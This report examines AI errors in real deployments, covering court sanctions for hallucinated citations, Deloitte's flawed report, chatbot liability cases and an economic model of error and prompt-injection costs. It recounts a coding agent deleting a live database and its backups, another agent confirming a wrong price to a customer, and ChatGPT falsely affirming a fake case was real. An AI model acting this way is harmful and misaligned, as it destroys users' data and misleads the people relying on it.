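The database has entries from as early as April 2023, but *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York that June, made the problem famous. A passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim, and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. One lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the answer was yes. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, the passenger's lawyers at first stood by them and submitted the text of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge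 ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000, partly because they had defended the fake cases instead of correcting the error.

Searching for the case names was enough to expose those errors. Two appeals from 2026 involved mostly real cases with false quotations, which a reader would notice only by opening the cases.

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a lawyer appealed about $33,000 in sanctions against a colleague and their law firm for suing without a proper investigation. Her reply brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. A reply is normally the last brief in an appeal, so the opponents could not point out the errors in a later one. The judges found the errors themselves and, about three months after she filed the brief, challenged her about them.

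The lawyer first said that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases", and did not admit using AI until the court asked her directly. She named several sources, including the AI products Casetext and vLex, but the court did not establish which tool produced the errors. It fined her $2,500 and wrote that a more forthcoming answer would probably have reduced the penalty.

Her side had nevertheless won the appeal six weeks earlier, when the court set aside the $33,000 in sanctions for reasons unrelated to the false quotations. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers sometimes win despite hallucinations because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

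The second appeal, the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), concerned a prison sentence for drug trafficking. The defendant's court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which drafted the main brief. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours but did not open the cases it quoted. The brief still contained three invented quotations and misdescribed two real cases, including one in which the court had upheld the kind of sentence increase that the brief said it had reversed.

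The judges' first clue was the file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". The lawyer's office had acquired the software in August 2025 and the court challenged him in February 2026, so the errors went unnoticed for about six months at most. He admitted them promptly, but the court still refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client has to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

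Other lawyers did have some kind of check. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), which summarises 19 US orders, includes a California lawyer who had ChatGPT "enhance" his briefs and then ran them through other AI tools to look for errors. In the opening brief, 21 of 23 case quotations were still fabricated, and the court fined him $10,000. Opposing lawyers aren't a dependable safeguard either. In a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, both sides cited hallucinated cases.

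Written policies can fail too. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The chair of its AI subcommittee filed quotations that did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not sanction the firm.

Some filings also contain invented facts. In a New Mexico murder appeal, ChatGPT made up police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

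### Consulting, customer service and software

Outside the courts, documented cases are fewer and the details patchier. The table shows four of the clearest.

| Case | Error | Check that could have caught it | Who noticed | Time until noticed | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, 2025 | Invented references in a government report | Looking up each reference | An academic | About seven weeks | A$97,587 refunded |
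| Air Canada, 2024 ruling | A chatbot promised a discount that the airline did not offer | Comparing the answer with the fare policy | Airline staff, when the customer claimed it | Up to 90 days after the flight | Liability for the false promise |
| Who Gives A Crap, 2026 | An agent confirmed a wrong price | Looking up the price | The customer doubted it, but the agent did not | Not published | Agent suspended |
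| PocketOS, 2026 | An agent deleted live data and its backups | Requiring confirmation before deletion | The company's chief executive | Not published | Three months of reservations |

#### Deloitte's report

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Deloitte used GPT-4o for part of the work, through a service that the department licensed and hosted, according to Briefly's *Deloitte is giving the Australian government a partial refund*. The version published in July 2025 did not mention the use of GPT-4o. SightsIn Plus reports that Deloitte had human experts review the final document, so its false references passed a human check before they reached the department.

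The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, didn't catch the errors either. Emails it released show that it learned of the problem from a journalist, who passed on a welfare academic's concerns. The department asked Deloitte for an answer the same day. The first press article appeared on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report. A corrected version of the report followed on 3 October, with more than a dozen of the earlier errors removed, according to Region.

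Deloitte refunded 22% of the contract. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) gives the exact sum from a Senate hearing, and the department confirmed to CFO Dive that the refund exceeded A$97,000.

Whether that was enough depends on how much of the report was still sound. *Deloitte AI report* (2025) gives the department's position that the substance and recommendations had not changed. It also quotes a critic who replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on a flawed and initially undisclosed method. Replacing the references doesn't settle the dispute. If the report's writers made a claim first and looked for a real source only after someone exposed the fake one, the new source shows that the claim has support, but not that the original analysis relied on it.

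#### Wrong answers to customers

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount up to 90 days after his flight. He applied with a death certificate, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024. The case concerned only one customer's discount, but the ruling is an early sign that companies are liable for what their chatbots promise.

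*Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a human error that an AI agent repeated at the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap in July 2026. An email told a subscriber that the price would rise from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24, when the new price was also for 48. The subscriber asked about it, and the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong price instead of correcting it or passing the question to a human.

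CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* calculates that the email implied a rise from $1.38 to $2.90 a roll, when the intended price was about $1.45. Checking the agent's answer against the email would have made the wrong price look right. The useful check was against another source, the company's price list, which is also the kind of check that worked best on faulty databases.

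#### A deleted database

PocketOS makes operations software for car-rental businesses. An agent in the coding tool Cursor had a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its backups. According to Good Morning America, PocketOS's chief executive, Crane, wrote that the company lost new customer sign-ups and three months of reservations.

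When Crane asked the agent about the deletion, it replied that it had guessed. That reply is weak evidence of what went wrong, since a model can generate a plausible confession as easily as any other text. The more useful finding is that the hosting service carried out a valid command for an irreversible deletion, and no software required confirmation first or stopped the agent from reaching live data.

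#### Payments and accounts

Well-documented public cases of losses from wrong payments or bookkeeping entries are hard to find. In one early report, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 748*, a PayPal assistant told a user in 2024 about a declined transaction that had never occurred. The known consequence was a call to customer service, and the entry relies on that user's account.

This gap doesn't show that such errors are rare. A company that overpays a supplier can ask for the money back without telling anyone else, and it may not know that an agent caused the error. In an example from Fortune (2026), a person asks an agent to find a shirt but not to buy it. If the agent buys one anyway, the payment records show a valid charge, and nothing links it to the instruction. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time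 records of their actions.

### Who pays for the error?

A lawyer who signs a court document is responsible for it, whoever or whatever wrote it. The largest sum in the US data is $110,204.38, which two lawyers owed in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* after briefs on their side cited 15 nonexistent cases and attributed invented quotations to eight real authorities. Of that sum, $15,500 was a penalty. The other $94,704.38, or 86%, covered the other side's legal fees, which suggests how much work false citations can make for an opponent.

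Clients can lose more than their lawyers do. In *Couvrette*, the court dismissed the claims permanently, and the Nebraska Supreme Court dismissed an appeal in a divorce case after finding 20 problematic authorities in the brief. Courts also have to do extra work, which a fine may not cover. In *Fletcher*, the judges checked the lawyer's explanation against online summaries of the cited cases and found none of the false quotations in them.

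When a chatbot misleads a customer, the company that deployed it usually bears the first loss. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* explains why a firm may be bound by its chatbot's promise under the doctrine of apparent authority. If a company's conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe that someone can speak for it, the company may have to honour what that person says. A chatbot with the company's branding and an official customer-service role gives the same impression, and a customer has little reason to check its answers.

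Losses are harder to recover from the maker of the AI tool. The court in *Farris* held that lawyers must verify citations even when the tool comes from a trusted legal technology provider. A claim against the provider would be a separate dispute and would depend on the contract, including any cap on damages. The provider's marketing might also matter. Charlotin has tracked what legal technology vendors promised about hallucinations and found that most overclaimed and later backtracked, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). A buyer who relied on an explicit promise would have a better argument than one who accepted a warning to check every answer.

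The law can also limit what professional firms owe. In documents from Australia's Department of Finance, Deloitte's letterhead carries a notice that a scheme under professional standards law limits its liability. Nothing published suggests that this limit affected the refund.

Insurance may cover less than companies expect. Lawyer Ex Machina's *Happy Thanksgiving 2025* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that several large insurers were seeking to exclude liability for AI risks in the United States in November 2025. The effect of any exclusion they obtained would depend on its wording. A narrow one might exclude only claims about AI products that the company sells, while a broad one could exclude an ordinary negligence claim against a law firm because someone had used a chatbot to draft one paragraph. Organisations that use these tools should therefore ask their insurers about specific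 errors, such as a wrong payment by an agent or a false citation in a report.

### What the records leave out

Court cases make up most of the public record partly because courts are unusually good at exposing errors. An opponent has a financial reason to look up every citation, a judge may check them again, and the resulting order is often public. A company's internal spreadsheets have no opposing party checking them. So the large number of legal cases doesn't show that language models make more errors in law than in finance or customer service.

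The count is incomplete even for courts. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared Charlotin's US figures in early June with the number of decisions that the two main legal databases had flagged for unverified citations.

| Source | Federal | State |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 |

The three sources roughly agree on federal cases, but Westlaw had fewer than half as many state cases as Charlotin. The sources may use different criteria, and The Volokh Conspiracy points out that many decisions by state trial courts never reach a searchable database. Charlotin's state count is probably too low for the same reason. He told the US broadcaster NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found, according to MPR News (2025).

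The records also contain some entries that may not involve AI, since people can misquote cases without it. Lee (2026) warns that inclusion in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, a barrister's collection that reached 100 entries in October, doesn't establish that anyone used AI.

The most serious gap is that nobody knows how many uses went well. The 361 US lawyer cases from 2026 would be 0.36% of 100,000 AI-assisted filings but only 0.004% of ten million, and the actual number of filings is unknown. The total is also tiny compared with all the litigation in US courts, according to Social Science Space. The rise in cases since 2023 could come from more errors per filing, more lawyers using AI, or more judges looking for it.

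Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court*, examined 114 US cases of AI-tainted filings and found that 90% of the firms involved had no more than 25 lawyers. Large firms may check their filings better, but small firms could also be over-represented because they handle more of the cases in which errors are caught. The analysis doesn't compare these cases with the number of filings that small firms make.

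Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations* (2026) describes a proposal to make US courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office. That would give a faster and more accurate count of sanctions. The AI Incident Database's entry on *Fletcher* (2026), for example, dates from April 2026, about seven months after the brief. But mandatory reporting wouldn't show how many filings used AI without a problem, or how many errors nobody noticed. Estimating those numbers would require an audit of a random sample of filings, including ones that no one had challenged.

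Such an audit would probably find that omissions make up a larger share of errors than the public records show. If a brief leaves out a precedent that would have won the case, the client may never learn why they lost.

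## Do these failures decide whether a deployment succeeds?

Errors and security risks affect whether a deployment succeeds, but nobody has shown that they usually decide it. Teams that run agents in production name reliability as their biggest challenge. In a large survey of companies investing in AI, however, doubts about accuracy ranked level with budgets and only just ahead of staff resistance and skill shortages. How much an error rate matters also depends on the task, because one workflow can easily tolerate a 2% rate that would ruin another.

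A deployment succeeds if the workflow stays in use and saves more than it costs. Most surveys use looser measures, which a company could meet while losing money on every document it processes. In a Gartner survey of 1,303 people, 22% of organisations had successfully scaled AI across several business units or took an "AI-first" approach (Kitson, 2026, *International report shows only a quarter of companies are scaling AI successfully*). In McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people, 44% said AI was "scaling" across their enterprise (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*).

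### Agents that reached production

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams with agents in use and survey answers about 86 deployed systems. When asked for their top priority in development, 38% of the practitioners chose technical performance, which covers reliability, robustness and scalability. Only 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

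These teams had deployed their agents anyway, mostly by limiting what the agents could do. In 68% of the systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers set the sequence of tasks in advance. Just over half of the systems serve the company's own employees, and the interviewed teams explained that errors have less serious consequences there and experts are nearby.

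Unreliability had therefore reduced the scope of these projects without stopping them. Among other constraints, five of the interviewed teams described correctness problems that grew with task complexity, and five described trouble connecting the agent to older systems with their own security and compliance rules.

The study can't show that reliability separates successful projects from failed ones, because it left out the failed ones. Its respondents were also developers, who see more of a project's technical problems than its budget decisions, and the researchers recruited many of them through their own networks. The data are from 2025. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that reliability had barely improved over 24 months of model releases, but it came out in February and doesn't cover the current models.

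### Why companies abandon projects

S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) reported that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives before production rose from 17% to 42% in a year. This often-cited figure is two years old, since the 1,006 respondents answered in October and November 2024. Some of the abandoned projects were presumably trials that successfully showed an idea wouldn't work.

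The five most common challenges in the survey were almost tied:

| Challenge | Organisations naming it |
|---|---|
| Confidence in accuracy | 29% |
| Budget | 29% |
| Staff resistance | 28% |
| Customer resistance | 27% |
| Skill shortages | 27% |

There is also some evidence that missing data contributes to failure. When choosing projects, 54% of organisations with below-average failure rates considered whether data was available, compared with 42% of those with above-average rates. But the organisations with fewer failures also weighed more factors overall, so the gap may reflect better management in general.

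Other surveys rank the causes differently. In November, Hale (2026) reported in *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'* that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects over unclear goals. A survey that Hale (2026) covered two weeks later, in *New report claims that while insufficient budget is the biggest barrier to*, ranked lack of budget first, although most bosses surveyed thought more money alone wouldn't help.

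The answer may depend on whom researchers ask, because engineers have an obvious reason to blame their managers, and managers have a reason to blame staff resistance. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026) summarises a study by the research institute RAND, based on interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers. Of the five root causes the interviewees gave, only one, problems that were too hard for AI, is directly about what models can do. The others were poor leadership, poor data, enthusiasm for technology for its own sake, and too little investment in infrastructure.

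Analysts, consultants and the trade press generally attribute failure to organisational factors such as workflow and skills, according to *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026). They are probably right about many projects, but organisational and technical causes overlap. A budget can run out because every output needs checking, and staff may resist a tool because it has misled them.

People can also resist a deployment more than its errors justify. *WhatsCode* (2025), a case study from WhatsApp, found that AI-written code had bugs about as often as human-written code. People treated a colleague's bug as an individual mistake but an AI's bug as a failure of the whole approach, which created pressure to check AI code more strictly.

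*The Deployment Wall* (2026), a conceptual paper, attributes failed deployments mainly to organisational problems. It concedes that model quality may be more decisive for very small organisations with simple data and few compliance duties.

### Did 95% of pilots fail?

The best-known figure on failed deployments comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIT's NANDA project. The report is usually quoted as finding that 95% of corporate generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit and loss. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the findings were not exactly an indictment of AI as a whole, although investors took them as one.

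The report's method can't support such a precise number for companies in general. Challapally and colleagues reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. None of these is a random sample of pilots. Companies choose which projects to disclose, and people at conferences may be unusually keen or frustrated. The samples are also small, since 5% of 52 organisations is two or three. Challapally and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

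A project with "no measurable effect" may still have had an effect. Only 39% of the practitioners surveyed by Pan and colleagues had compared their agent with existing software or human work, and 26% thought no meaningful comparison existed, so many useful projects would have trouble proving a return. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, January 2026) described new S&P survey results in which companies struggled to measure returns but saw most projects as delivering value.

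The MIT NANDA report's interviews can suggest why projects struggle, but its 95% figure isn't a failure rate. Nor is the figure evidence about hallucination, because the report didn't measure the pilots' error rates. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) dismisses the report as clickbait with obvious flaws, which goes too far if it means ignoring the interviews.

### Time saved after fixing mistakes

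Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, came closer to measuring the time lost to errors. HCAMag's *AI productivity gains offset by rework costs, study finds* reports that the company surveyed 3,200 employees and leaders in November 2025. Respondents estimated that correcting, clarifying and rewriting AI output took up about 37% of the time AI had saved them.

On those figures, ten hours saved become a net gain of 6.3 hours. But Workday's *Beyond Productivity* finds that only 14% of employees consistently see a net gain, so the gains must be uneven or unreliable. The figures are people's own estimates, which include rewriting for style but leave out the effects of errors that nobody noticed.

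Individual gains don't always show up in company profits. In the McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% attributed any operating profit to it, about the same as in 2025. Profit is a harsh test for a single workflow, because a saving of £50,000 a year would be too small to notice in a large company's accounts. People often misjudge their own productivity, though, so the 80% figure is a lenient measure.

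Twenty percent said that running costs had limited their use of AI, but the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed found the cost of running a model negligible compared with the cost of the experts' time it replaced.

Tinkoff and colleagues also found that nearly three-quarters of the 92 respondents who reported the largest gains had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. These respondents were also more likely to have decided when a person must check the output. Successful companies may just have more money for redesign and checking. Still, the finding suggests that errors and organisation overlap as explanations, because deciding who checks what is organisational work, much of which exists because models make mistakes.

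### When a company can afford an error rate

Suppose a British company pays £6 to have a clerk process an invoice. A model costs £0.10 per invoice and makes a mistake on 2% of them. A reviewer costs £1.50 per invoice and catches 60% of the mistakes, and each missed mistake costs £200 on average. The saving per invoice is

*h* − *c* − *r* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L*,

where *h* is the human cost, *c* the model cost, *r* the review cost, *p* the probability of an error, *d* the share of errors caught and *L* the loss per missed error. For this company it is

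6 − 0.10 − 1.50 − 0.02 × 0.4 × 200 = £2.80.

Without the reviewer, the company saves £1.50 on checking but pays for every mistake, so the saving falls to £6 − £0.10 − 0.02 × £200 = £1.90.

The next table changes only the loss per missed error.

| Loss per missed error | Saving without review | Saving with review |
|---|---|---|
| £20 | £5.50 | £4.24 |
| £200 | £1.90 | £2.80 |
| £550 | −£5.10 | £0.00 |
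| £5,000 | −£94.10 | −£35.60 |

The company should skip the review if an error costs £20 and keep the clerk if it costs £5,000. The model is equally accurate in every row. With the same reviewer and a £5,000 error, skipping the review would break even only if the model's error rate fell to 0.22%, about a ninth of the current rate.

Review saves money when *pdL* is greater than *r*, which in this example means a loss above £125 per missed error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field on a document. A bank account number should be checked at a confidence level that would be fine for a delivery date. If this reviewer caught only 30% of the mistakes, the saving would be £1.60, less than with no review.

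Some tasks tolerate far more errors. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) assumes that sending a support request to the wrong team costs five times as much as having a person sort it. At that ratio, the model should route a request itself when it has more than an 80% chance of being right. The paper stresses that its conclusions depend on this ratio, which is an assumption.

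*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) makes a simpler comparison, between the expected cost of getting a correct answer from a model and the cost of an expert. This works well when a wrong answer is obvious and the user can discard it, as with code that fails a test. The comparison leaves out the main harm from a silent error, which comes after somebody has relied on the wrong answer.

The invoice formula is also incomplete because it leaves out the clerk's mistakes. If the clerk's uncaught mistakes affect 1% of invoices and also cost £200 each, processing an invoice by hand costs £8, and the model saves £4.80.

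The formula also omits the cost of setting the system up, which poor integration can raise. Suppose connecting the model to the accounting software costs £100,000. At £2.80 an invoice, a company with 50,000 invoices a year recovers that in under nine months. A company with 2,000 needs about 18 years, so its project would fail even with the same error rate.

### Measuring the error rate on your own documents

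Published error rates are a poor substitute for *p*, because they come from different documents, models and definitions of an error. A company can estimate its own rate by checking a random sample of its model's output before reviewers correct it. The sample should come from everything the model will handle. If staff pick the documents, they may leave out the awkward scans and foreign invoices on which the model does worst.

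The graders need a written standard for what counts as an error, because Fox and colleagues got very different error rates for the same clinical notes under strict and lenient instructions. They should also read the source document before the output, or they tend to miss omissions. Having two people grade some of the same items shows whether the standard is clear enough.

If a sample of 300 items has no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. In general, the highest plausible rate after a clean sample is about three divided by the number of items. The company that loses £5,000 per missed error would therefore need about 1,360 clean invoices to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 0.22%. It would need more if most of the invoices came from a few suppliers, because errors on the same layout tend to repeat.

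Suppose instead that the graders find six errors in 300 invoices. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. With a £200 loss and the original reviewer, the saving is between roughly £0.96 and £3.84, so the project makes money across the whole range. Without review, the result ranges from a loss of £2.70 to a saving of £4.50. Review therefore also protects the company against a loss if the true error rate is higher than estimated.

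Severity grades show where the average loss comes from. If five of the six errors would cost £20 each and the sixth, a duplicate payment, would cost £1,100, the average is £200 per error. Almost all of that comes from one invoice, and another sample could easily contain two such invoices or none. The company should estimate the rate of serious errors separately, from a larger sample if necessary, and aim its checks at them. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) similarly recommends allocating limited review time according to the impact of an error and the reviewer's ability to fix it, as well as the chance that the item is wrong.

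The measurement also needs repeating. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because newer ones had broken their workflows. Two teams used a judge model to send doubtful answers to experts, and also checked a random sample of the confident answers. The random sample can catch silent errors that a confidence score misses.

### Why an average loss misleads for prompt injection

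A random sample of ordinary invoices will probably contain no injected instructions, so it can't be used to measure the risk of prompt injection. Even with a good estimate, the formula would make the risk look smaller than it is.

In the earlier example of a business that processes 100,000 documents a year, the annual chance of at least one successful attack was about 5%. If a successful attacker could take £2 million, the average loss is £100,000 a year, or £1 per document. Subtracting that from the £2.80 saving per document leaves £1.80, so the project still looks profitable on average. But the company would most likely lose nothing for several years and then lose £2 million, which is more than seven years of savings.

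The average also assumes that the chance of an error is unrelated to how much damage it does. That is roughly true of a misread date, but attackers seek out the accounts with the most money and the actions with the least supervision. They also repeat an attack that works until somebody blocks it. The 5% estimate therefore applies only if attackers don't respond to success.

It is safer to start from the largest loss the agent could cause. If the payment software capped the total an attacker could take at £5,000, the company would earn that back in about 1,800 invoices and could decide whether to go ahead without an accurate attack success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* counts limits on the severity of failures as part of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and predictable confidence. Such limits also help with rare accidents, such as an agent deleting a live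 database.

The teams in Pan and colleagues' interviews mostly prioritized output quality and relied on restrictions for security, such as read-only access or permissions that mirror the user's own. One agent investigates faults and writes reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Prompt injection may therefore limit deployment mainly by keeping companies from ever giving certain work to an agent, which surveys of abandoned projects don't count.
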